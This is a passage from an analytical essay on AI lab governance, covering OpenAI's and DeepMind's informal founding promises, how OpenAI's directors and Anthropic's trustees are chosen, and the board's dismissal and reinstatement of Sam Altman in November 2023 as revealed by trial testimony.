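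It is particularly hard to say when an unwritten promise was broken. A written gift agreement could have defined a specific breach, such as selling shares to investors. OpenAI changed in stages, first creating a subsidiary and then making larger deals with Microsoft. Without a written definition, Musk and OpenAI could each point to a different stage as the one that mattered.

Personal trust can make the problem worse. Suing a friend or former partner usually ends any hope of repairing the relationship, so people may wait and hope that the other side will change its mind. If they wait too long, they can lose the right to sue. Musk may not have waited for this reason, especially since he had supported the subsidiary. Founders who rely on a friend's promise would be wise to write down what would count as breaking it.

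### DeepMind's attempts to become independent

DeepMind's founders sold their London lab to Google in 2014, and Google then covered its large losses. The founders reportedly made it a condition of the sale that Google would not use their technology for military purposes. They then negotiated for years for more independence.

DeepMind proposed several arrangements, including a partial separation from Google and a legal structure used by non-profits. According to people familiar with the talks, it reasoned that a single company should not control AI as powerful as it hoped to build. Google ended the negotiations in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021).

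DeepMind's leaders could make their case to the people who ran Google, but Google owned the lab. Baker and colleagues show why ownership changes the value of an informal promise. If a supplier owns its workshop, a buyer who refuses to pay a promised bonus still has to bargain for the goods, but a buyer who owns the workshop already owns the goods and can keep them. Google could likewise break an informal promise to DeepMind's founders and still own their research, computers and brand.

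Ownership does not always make promises less reliable. An independent supplier is tempted to spend effort making its goods attractive to other customers so that it can demand a better price. A DeepMind with more freedom might have looked for other partners in the same way. Google had bought the lab and was funding it, so it had good reason to refuse that freedom even if its executives liked and respected the founders.

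Baker and colleagues also found that a company cannot fully recreate the incentives of an outside market once it brings work in-house. This supports an older argument by the economist Oliver Williamson. If a parent company could reliably promise to interfere with a unit only when that would help, mergers would have almost no drawbacks, and one enormous firm could run everything. Google could sincerely promise to leave DeepMind alone in ordinary times, but it would still decide what counted as an exception.

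Promises of this kind also depend on who is in charge. Larry Page ran Google when it bought DeepMind, but Sundar Pichai was running both Google and its parent, Alphabet, when the talks ended. A new chief executive inherits a company's contracts, but may not know about all of his predecessor's informal understandings or feel bound by them. The change of leadership may have had nothing to do with Google's refusal, though, because under either man Google had strong commercial reasons to keep control.

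DeepMind's founders would have had more bargaining power before the sale, when Google needed their signatures and they could have made independence a condition of signing. Afterwards, their main threat was to leave and take other researchers with them. That gave them influence because Google depended on them, but they also depended on Google's money and computing power.

Google's public promises were also easy to change. In 2018, after staff protests over Project Maven, a military contract, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped this pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

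More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider the deal. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, had tried for months to change Google's position and had sought support from Jeff Dean, then its chief scientist. He resigned in June. His access to Dean had given him a chance to argue his case, but neither of them had an owner's power to insist on a change.

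In May, a group of London staff began trying to form a union, which could give them a formal right to negotiate. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. The two sides soon disagreed about which employees the union should represent. A Google spokesperson said the company would continue to negotiate in good faith.

In August 2026 DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as the lab's chief executive and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations without the chief executive's title and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of highly capable AI.

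Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan anonymously that the change moved power to Google's California headquarters and reduced the lab's independence. One called it a small step in a gradual trend. Google disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy and that Hassabis would remain in London. The new reporting line shows how much of DeepMind's separate status Google could alter by itself, though it does not prove the engineers right about how Google will behave.

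### Who bore the loss

OpenAI's founders could rely on trust instead of a contract while they needed one another and had little to divide. By late 2017 they were discussing much larger sums and who would control them. Trust had a narrower role at DeepMind from the start. Google had bought the company, and the founders trusted Google to use its formal rights with restraint.

Musk lost his influence over an organisation he had helped fund, and his donations gave him no share of its later value. He was wealthy enough to start a competitor and pay for a long lawsuit. OpenAI lost his money when it badly needed computing power, but its remaining founders eventually found a much richer partner in Microsoft.

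DeepMind's founders at least received money for their company and years of expensive support for their research. Staff who had joined because of the lab's independence or its limits on military work had less protection. They could protest, organise or resign, but they could not hold Google to terms it had never given them.

Independence would not necessarily have kept DeepMind out of military work. OpenAI and xAI signed similar deals with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. An independent DeepMind could have made the same choice as Anthropic, but only if its leaders were willing to risk similar penalties.

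The public had the weakest position in both cases. A relational contract holds because one party can punish the other by ending the relationship, but people who might benefit from safer AI had no donations to stop and no partnership to leave. If a lab's founders all decide that an old promise is inconvenient, none of them has a reason to enforce it for anyone else.

The California Attorney General, who oversees charities in the state, declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, but six months later obtained written commitments from OpenAI about its mission and its non-profit's control of the company. DeepMind was an ordinary company when its founders sold it to Google, so no charity regulator could demand similar terms.

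## How directors and trustees are chosen

If a lab's founders all decide to drop a promise, the directors and trustees above them are best placed to object. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the founders chose many of the first directors and trustees, who then helped choose the next ones.

Filling a seat usually takes four steps. Someone suggests names, a committee checks the candidates, anyone with a veto can use it, and the people with the formal right to appoint then vote. Charters usually set out the vote in detail but leave open where the names come from.

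Acquaintance matters most when directors draw up the shortlist. Suppose 200 people are qualified for a seat and the current directors know 20 of them. Without breaking a rule or doing a friend a favour, the directors shortlist eight people they know and two strangers found by a search firm. If all ten are equally good and the vote is fair, there is still an 80% chance that the seat goes to someone the directors know, although they know only 10% of the qualified people.

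Personal connections can also affect the later steps of the selection. A committee can learn more about a candidate whose former colleagues it knows, so a stranger may look riskier. A director can object that a candidate would not fit in, and rarely has to prove it.

The OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees both choose their own successors, as the boards of many charities and universities do. This prevents appointments by investors who might care only about profit, or by politicians who might want to control a lab. It also makes it hard for outsiders to correct the choice if either group keeps appointing people like itself.

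### OpenAI's directors before 2023

OpenAI's founders held several of its first board seats. The table lists most of the outside directors who joined them. Sue Yoon was also a director in 2019, but little is public about how OpenAI chose her.

| Director | Served | Known connection |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | 2017–2021 | Ran Open Philanthropy, a funder |
| Adam D'Angelo | From 2018 | Ran Quora, in which Y Combinator had invested while Sam Altman was its president |
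| Tasha McCauley | 2018–2023 | Technology entrepreneur active in effective altruism |
| Reid Hoffman | By 2019–2023 | Early donor to OpenAI and a director of Microsoft |
| Shivon Zilis | 2020–2023 | Advised OpenAI and worked for Elon Musk |
| Will Hurd | 2021–2023 | Former congressman; no earlier tie widely reported |
| Helen Toner | 2021–2023 | Had worked at Open Philanthropy |

Most of these directors and trustees had a link to a funder or an executive before they joined. That is normal for a young non-profit, which often has to find directors among its donors and advisers. Hoffman also sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft, which created an interlock (a link between organisations that share a director). Microsoft became OpenAI's largest investor while he served on both.

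Toner joined the board in the year Karnofsky left, which could look as if Open Philanthropy had kept its seat. She was then director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had helped fund. OpenAI (2021) emphasised her knowledge of AI policy, and Greg Brockman praised her thinking about long-term risks. Open Philanthropy funded so much of this small field that a search for an expert on it would probably have turned up several people with similar links.

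Directors' connections poorly predicted how they later behaved. D'Angelo had a business link to Altman through Y Combinator but voted to dismiss him in November 2023.

### The empty seats of 2023

Three outside directors left OpenAI's board in the first half of 2023. Hoffman cited possible conflicts with his investments in other AI companies, Zilis left as Musk prepared a competitor, and Hurd left to run for president. That reduced the board from nine members to six: Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who all worked at OpenAI, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, who did not.

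The six could not agree on replacements. That November, *The New York Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that the directors had vetted four candidates for one seat without choosing any. Altman's suggestions included Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, who later told the journalist Keach Hagey that other directors assumed anyone Altman named would be loyal to him.

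The outside directors had some reason to be wary. With six directors, an appointment that needs a majority takes four votes, so either group of three could block the other's candidate. One new ally, however well qualified, would have given either side four votes out of seven and control of the board.

Chesky's account also shows a drawback of judging candidates by their connections. A chief executive usually knows many capable people, and if the other directors reject everyone he knows, they rule out good candidates as well as his loyal friends. The directors could have asked a search firm for names that neither side had suggested, although each side would still have tried to guess how those candidates would vote.

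The failure to agree on new directors also made it easier for the existing ones to remove Altman. Dismissing him took four votes on a board of six, but would have taken five on a full board of nine.

### A more conventional board

After Altman's return, D'Angelo was the only outside director who stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers. In 2024 the board added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer; Fidji Simo, then head of the delivery company Instacart; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, joined in January 2025.

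These directors had run or advised large institutions, and few had come up through AI research or effective altruism. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, was an exception. When he joined the board in August 2024, OpenAI described his research on the safety and reliability of AI models and put him on the safety committee. Altman also sat on that committee until September, even though its job was to oversee the company he ran.

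In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, who founded the Latin American bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, to the boards of both its Foundation and the company. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interprets the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, which OpenAI was considering for as early as 2027. Preparing for a listing is reason enough to appoint bankers, whether or not they have friends at OpenAI. BNY had also signed a contract to use OpenAI's technology in 2025, and Vélez had once worked at Sequoia Capital, an investor in OpenAI. Such business links are so common among people who run large companies that they do little to explain why OpenAI chose these two.

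The same appointments gave the Foundation two more directors who also have duties to the business. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that, for people in this position, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". This problem can affect even a director who knows no one at the company.

Simo's later career shows another way for a director to become close to management. She left the board in 2025 to run OpenAI's applications business under Altman, whom she had helped supervise. Her experience at Instacart could easily explain the hire. But if directors know such jobs are possible, some may be less willing to annoy the person who offers them.

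### Paul Christiano's appointment

When Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, he also took a seat on its safety committee, as the OpenAI Foundation announced.

Christiano has had close ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. He advised Open Philanthropy on its grant to OpenAI, and from 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. After leaving, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He became one of Anthropic's first trustees in 2023 and stepped down in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute.

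He has kept a post at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Because of his OpenAI seat, he now stays out of the center's work on OpenAI and out of all its evaluations of AI models. His recusal limits the conflict of interest, but the government can no longer use one of its best-known specialists for some of the work he knows best.

The California Attorney General's conditions already required the Foundation to find another director who sat only on its own board. Few people had Christiano's technical record, so a committee that did not know him might well have chosen him. OpenAI's leaders did know him, which may have made appointing a demanding critic seem less risky.

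In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that no AI developer, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He estimated a 15% chance that people would catastrophically and permanently lose control of AI within three years. He added that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they could verify.

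Some readers of the statement thought the seat would make him less outspoken. One critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that such ties had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways". The critic gave up membership of Constellation, a workspace for AI safety researchers, because of Christiano's influence there. Another reader replied that it might make sense for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and give up their public voice while others stay independent.

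A third person asked about the agreement Christiano had signed when he left OpenAI. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement, which banned criticism, and that he had not discussed it publicly before. He said he owned no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and still owned none. One reader who had raised his silence as a concern found his longer explanation reasonable.

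Christiano might give OpenAI's leaders the benefit of the doubt because they are former colleagues, or he might be harder on the company because it competes with old friends at Anthropic. His forecast gives him a strong reason to want a delay if he thinks a model is dangerous, whoever built it.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic described its trust publicly in 2023, in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic's outside lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. The first trustees therefore had little immediate power over the board, but they could choose who would hold the larger powers later.

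*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post, quotes a report that Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. Existing trustees could not have chosen them by vote because there were none yet.

| Trustee | Served | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | From 2023 | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; formerly at GiveWell, a charity evaluator |
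| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Runs RAND, a research organisation |
| Paul Christiano | 2023–2024 | Founded the Alignment Research Center |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023–2026 | Runs Evidence Action, a global health charity |
| Zachary Robinson | 2023–2026 | Ran Effective Ventures US, an effective altruism organisation |
| Richard Fontaine | From 2025 | Runs the Center for a New American Security |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | 2026 | Former California Supreme Court justice |
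| Ben Bernanke | From July 2026 | Former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | From October 2026 | Harvard astrophysicist |

The first group had clear ties to the founders' network. Christiano had shared a house with Dario Amodei and written papers with him. Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, co-founded GiveWell and ran Open Philanthropy, where Robinson had worked. Matheny had founded the Georgetown centre that employed Toner, by then a director of OpenAI. But the community of people who took both philanthropy and the dangers of AI seriously was small, so choosing people for shared beliefs could have produced much the same list.

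Zinner reports from the final prospectus that existing trustees now appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms renewable without limit. They must give advance notice to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. When it announced Fontaine's appointment, Anthropic wrote that the trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic". Notice and consultation give executives a chance to discourage a candidate before the vote, but not a veto.

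Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. According to KSL, Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board. The exemption allows Amodei, a founder, to help vet directors, even though the trust is a safeguard against the founders' influence.

There is some evidence that this kind of involvement matters. Anil Shivdasani and David Yermack studied large American companies in the 1990s and found that the companies appointed fewer independent outsiders when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, or when there was no such committee. Powerful chief executives may both join these committees and attract friendly directors for other reasons, so committee membership was not necessarily the cause. The finding may also apply less to Daniela Amodei, because she is the president, not the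 chief executive, and the trustees do not need the committee's approval for their own appointments.

Annual terms let the trustees drop an inactive colleague without a dispute. They could also make a trustee who wants another term reluctant to upset the others, because the others can let the term run out without giving a reason.

### How quickly a founding network fades

A simple model shows how long a group that chooses its successors might resemble its founders. Suppose that each new trustee is, with probability w, an acquaintance who belongs to the same network as a current trustee picked at random. Otherwise the new trustee comes from the wider pool of qualified people, of whom a share b belong to the founders' network. If s₀ is the share of trustees from that network at the start, the expected share after n complete changes of membership is:

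s_n = b + (s₀ − b)wⁿ

Suppose all the first trustees and 10% of the wider pool belong to the same network. If trustees choose from their own networks 80% of the time and from the wider pool otherwise, the network's expected share of trustees falls to 82% after every trustee has been replaced once, 68% after the second full replacement and 56% after the third. If they choose from their own networks 40% of the time, the share falls to 46%, 24% and 16%.

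The model leaves out voting, which could stop the decline. If three of five trustees always prefer members of their own network, they can outvote the other two and fill every vacancy with another member. The founders' network could then keep its majority indefinitely.

This does not seem to have happened at Anthropic. Of the five founding trustees, only Shah remains. The four later appointees came from national security, law, economics and physics, and none had made a career in effective altruism or AI safety. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Daniela Amodei as saying that Stubbs had followed evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". That is a useful quality in a trustee, but we can't tell from an executive's praise whether he would oppose her.

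The wider range of trustees has reduced one kind of personal tie, but it may also have increased the trustees' dependence on management, because trustees with less technical knowledge have to rely more on what the company's staff tell them. No trustee since Christiano has been an AI safety researcher, although Anthropic's share filing lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

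### Departures and unpublished rules

Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left the following April. The trust then had only three trustees for more than a year, so two could form a majority. According to Anthropic's announcement, Bahl and Robinson ended their terms when Cuéllar joined.

Kahn reports that Cuéllar left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He had helped choose the directors who supervise the managers he went to work for. Stubbs filled another empty seat in October, but Cuéllar's was still vacant when Anthropic sold its shares in November.

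Cuéllar, a former judge with public policy experience, was an obvious candidate for that job, and no public evidence suggests that the prospect of it affected what he did as a trustee. But the rule against financial interests covers only what trustees own while they serve, not jobs they might later take at the company. A waiting period before trustees could take such jobs would address this concern and have few drawbacks.

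Outsiders had little chance to check the rules before the listing. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, Bilanz's German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported in October 2026 that the trust's terms were still undisclosed. loops noted at the time that unpublished rules might govern how trustees were chosen, and that a separate voting agreement might commit the trustees to elect certain directors. Such an agreement would have left the trustees less free to choose directors than the public charter suggested.

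### The founders' voting company

The founders keep their influence through the company that holds the special share. Its seven members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. If each has an equal say, the Amodei siblings need two of the others to form a majority.

The arrangement lets founders reduce their financial stake in Anthropic without losing power over its decisions. Their ordinary shares make up roughly a tenth of the company, and each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still help decide how to vote the special share.

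Ben Mann is not one of the seven founders in the group, although he left OpenAI with them and has worked at Anthropic since it began. According to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026), the company's filing describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder" but gives him no part in voting the share. A spokesperson said that it was still fair to call him a co-founder and that his role had not changed. The company has not publicly explained why the group excludes him.

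A recent quarrel is an unlikely explanation for Mann's absence from the list of Anthropic's co-founders, because Dario Amodei was already describing the company as having seven in 2024, and a company video that December featured seven. Mann still jointly leads Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental arm. His case shows why a list of old colleagues is a poor guide to power, since someone can share the founders' history without sharing their formal rights.

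The seven can also name their successors in confidential, ranked lists, according to Dina. Outsiders therefore cannot see whom each founder trusts as a successor, or whether the choices would keep control within the same circle.

The founders cannot overrule the trustees alone. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, they would first have to persuade employees to vote their shares with them.

At OpenAI in 2023, employees defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given a similar alliance of leaders and staff a formal role. The staff could protect the company from trustees who made a serious mistake, or refuse to help founders trying to escape a reasonable restriction. But the founders hire and lead these employees, many of whom joined because they trusted the founders, so the trustees would probably start any such dispute at a disadvantage.

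### Familiar appointees

Founders have good reasons to appoint people they know. They want someone who understands the technology, cares about the mission and will not give way when investors offer a better price. A famous stranger may have little time for the job and never learn enough to ask hard questions. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve Anthropic's mission but could also raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

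Someone who owes their seat to the founders may find it unpleasant to oppose them, even when no money is at stake. Friends also tend to accept each other's explanations. A trustee who has admired the founders' judgement for ten years may sincerely see a broken promise as a sensible change of plan.

Directors with personal ties to a chief executive can still vote to remove him, as happened on OpenAI's first board. Sutskever had founded the company with Altman, and D'Angelo had a business link to Altman, yet both voted to dismiss him. Long acquaintance can give directors the evidence and confidence to act, but it can also make a break more bitter.

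The best board probably mixes one or two people who know the founders well with several who do not. Its members can then compare judgements, as long as the second group has enough time and staff to form its own. It also helps if different people suggest candidates. For example, Anthropic's trustees could reserve one seat for a candidate from an open search and still keep the final vote.

### Whether trustees have opposed the founders

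If Anthropic's trustees removed a director the founders wanted to keep, or elected one the founders opposed, that would be strong evidence of the trustees' independence, because trustees who always deferred to the founders would be very unlikely to do either. It would not show that the trustees were right, and a falling-out between old friends could lead to the same vote.

No such case is publicly known, but this is much weaker evidence that the trustees are deferential than a public clash would be that they are independent. Suppose an observer thinks the trustees are equally likely to be willing or unwilling to oppose the founders, and that the chance of a public clash in their first three years was 20% if they were willing and 2% if they were not. A clash would raise the probability that they are willing from 50% to 91%, while three years without one would lower it only to 45%.

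Trustees may also influence decisions without a public dispute. The founders could drop a plan because they expect an objection, or the trustees could settle a disagreement in a private meeting. Since the trustees can give advice as well as elect directors, much of their influence could work this way. But outsiders can't infer such influence from the absence of public disputes, since there would also be none if the trustees had never objected to anything.

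The trustees can speak publicly without removing anyone. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to repeat every year, ends with a commentary from them. They could use it to report how often they disagreed with management and what happened next, without revealing anything confidential about a model.

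## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back on 21 November. Testimony and exhibits from Musk's lawsuit, most of them public only since 2025, show what several of the people involved knew, whom they trusted and when they changed their minds. No other dispute at an AI lab has left such a full record, so this is the best available case for testing how much personal ties matter.

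### How the complaints reached the directors

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the board acted. He testified in October 2025 that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Several directors then left in quick succession, which made the removal feasible.

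This is unusually direct evidence that personal ties affected the timing of the dismissal, but it shows only what Sutskever believed about the other directors, not how they would have voted. Shivon Zilis, a director who left in 2023, testified that she had also raised concerns about Altman internally a couple of times, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

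Fortune (2026) reported that Sutskever eventually confided in Helen Toner, who described his approach to her as a starting point for the decision. He then spoke with the three outside directors (Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley). One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo alleging that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman, who chaired the board.

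Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried it would leak. He kept the discussions from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". Because of the secrecy, nobody sympathetic to Altman could point out mistakes.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She had complained about Altman's management before, writing in a September 2022 document, apparently shared with him, that "constant panic" over projects and people was causing chaos, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Under oath, Murati stood by her criticisms but called them "completely management related". She also testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety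 review, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

Sutskever did little to check what Murati gave him. He did not ask Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, or several others whom the memo named as possible witnesses. He testified that doing so had not occurred to him and that he "fully believed" Murati. He heard a claim about why Altman had left the startup investor Y Combinator third-hand, through Murati's account of a conversation with another executive. Altman has denied that Y Combinator fired him. Sutskever said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

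Sutskever's working relationship with Murati was enough for him to accept claims that he would probably have checked if a stranger had made them. Nothing in this testimony shows that the two were friends outside work.

Sutskever and Murati gave different accounts of what Murati wanted. Sutskever told the jury he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", Reuters reported. Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. The two accounts are compatible, because she could have discussed his removal at length without deciding to support it. Sutskever may also have taken her complaints as more support for removing Altman than she intended.

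### What the directors said they had not been told

Toner and McCauley both testified that they had doubted Altman's truthfulness. In McCauley's deposition, excerpted by Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, she agreed that six incidents had contributed to the dismissal:

- Altman told the board that OpenAI's safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4, which the directors came to believe was untrue.
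- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had begun in India without the required safety review.
- He did not tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He said the legal department had told him that a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review.
- He wrongly claimed that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert as a director. The candidates had included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher.

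Toner added that Altman had tried to remove D'Angelo in April 2023. Altman wrote to the board that D'Angelo had too large a conflict of interest, because his company Quora offered a product built on several labs' models. Toner thought this fell well short of the directors' agreed standard for a conflict, which concerned companies training rival models. She believed Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove someone who had begun to supervise them more actively.

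She also testified that Altman had considered giving several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Will Hurd's political campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board. He dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. Such a large gift could have made it harder for Hurd to supervise Altman, even if neither man saw it as a payment for loyalty.

Altman disputes the charge of dishonesty. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he told the jury, and he attributed some of the conflict to "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He has described ChatGPT as a "research preview" of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. But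 he acknowledged he probably had not emailed the directors about the release, according to court documents reviewed by GeekWire.

His explanation is more convincing for ChatGPT than for the safety reviews. Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular, so a chief executive might honestly have thought its release too minor to report. Whether a panel had approved a feature was a simpler question, but the directors could still have asked Kwon and the panel's members what had happened before deciding whether Altman had lied or made a mistake.

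### The first three days

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told her that night.

On Friday Murati called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but the directors had not consulted it. At noon they dismissed Altman and said in a public statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The statement gave Robison (2023) few details to report in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours.

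Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, and a handful of other researchers had resigned by Friday night. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign.

On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By 8:25 that evening, Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary where Altman and his colleagues could work, with papers ready to file on Monday. Altman was also negotiating with the board about coming back.

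In the 14 hours after the negotiations broke down on Sunday, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. She told him things looked "directionally very bad" and that the directors had explained to her all their reasons why he could not be chief executive. When Altman asked why the board had been saying all weekend that it wanted him back, Murati replied that the board wanted a new chief executive that night. She added that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

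Murati had tried to reverse Altman's dismissal by rehiring him. When Altman asked whether D'Angelo knew, she said yes. As interim chief executive she could presumably hire people, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, whom Murati described to Altman as "rando twitch guy".

The board still had all the formal powers it had held on Friday, and it used them to reject Altman's return and appoint a third chief executive in three days. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who joined them. On Monday morning Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, described Altman and Brockman as already working for Microsoft, but they never started there.

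### The employee letter

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI employees circulated a letter threatening to join Microsoft's new subsidiary unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 750 of the company's roughly 770 employees eventually signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too.

The signatories complained that the board had replaced Murati against the company's interests. Toner testified that Murati had not wanted to remain interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner thought Murati could have helped by telling her team that her own complaints had been a significant factor. Instead, Toner said, Murati waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

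That description comes from someone whose plan had failed partly because Murati withdrew her help, so it may be unfair. Murati told the court that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Defending the dismissal in public would have exposed her as a source and might have driven more employees away. But her silence left employees without information that could have changed some of their minds.

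Murati texted Scott early on Monday that the board was close to resigning. When he asked if it was real this time, she told him that Sutskever had signed the petition. Sutskever was one of the four directors who had removed Altman, and he was now publicly asking the other three to leave.

### Choosing directors by text message

Altman spent much of Tuesday exchanging messages about possible directors with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. The messages first appeared with most of the names hidden, but GeekWire later published the names from a version shown at the trial.

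| Candidate | Microsoft's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google's cloud business | Nadella objected; Scott wrote "strong, strong no" | Did not join |
| Bing Gordon, former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected | Did not join |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined in March 2024 |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Smith called him too "mercurial" and risky | Joined after Altman's return |

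Nadella testified that he opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. None of the people Microsoft suggested had a background in AI safety. Asked why, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem and wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from blowing up.

By evening Altman had proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. He said he did not like the arrangement but wanted to save the company, and he asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers' phone number. OpenAI announced the agreement that night. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

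Microsoft had no seat or vote on OpenAI's non-profit board. Its investment agreement gave it approval over some major decisions, such as a merger or a change of structure, but the examples GeekWire found did not include choosing the non-profit's directors. GeekWire therefore called Microsoft's role close to a "shadow veto". Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored him.

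Both descriptions are partly right. Altman asked Microsoft's executives about candidates before the existing directors had agreed to anything, and there is no sign that he pressed for anyone the executives firmly rejected. But the directors evidently won some concessions, since Summers joined despite Smith's objection and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat. The messages became public through Musk's lawsuit, in which his lawyers wanted to show that Microsoft had too much influence. They include little of what D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley said to one another that day.

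### The approach to Anthropic

While Altman was negotiating his return, OpenAI's directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on Saturday or Sunday. The board then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

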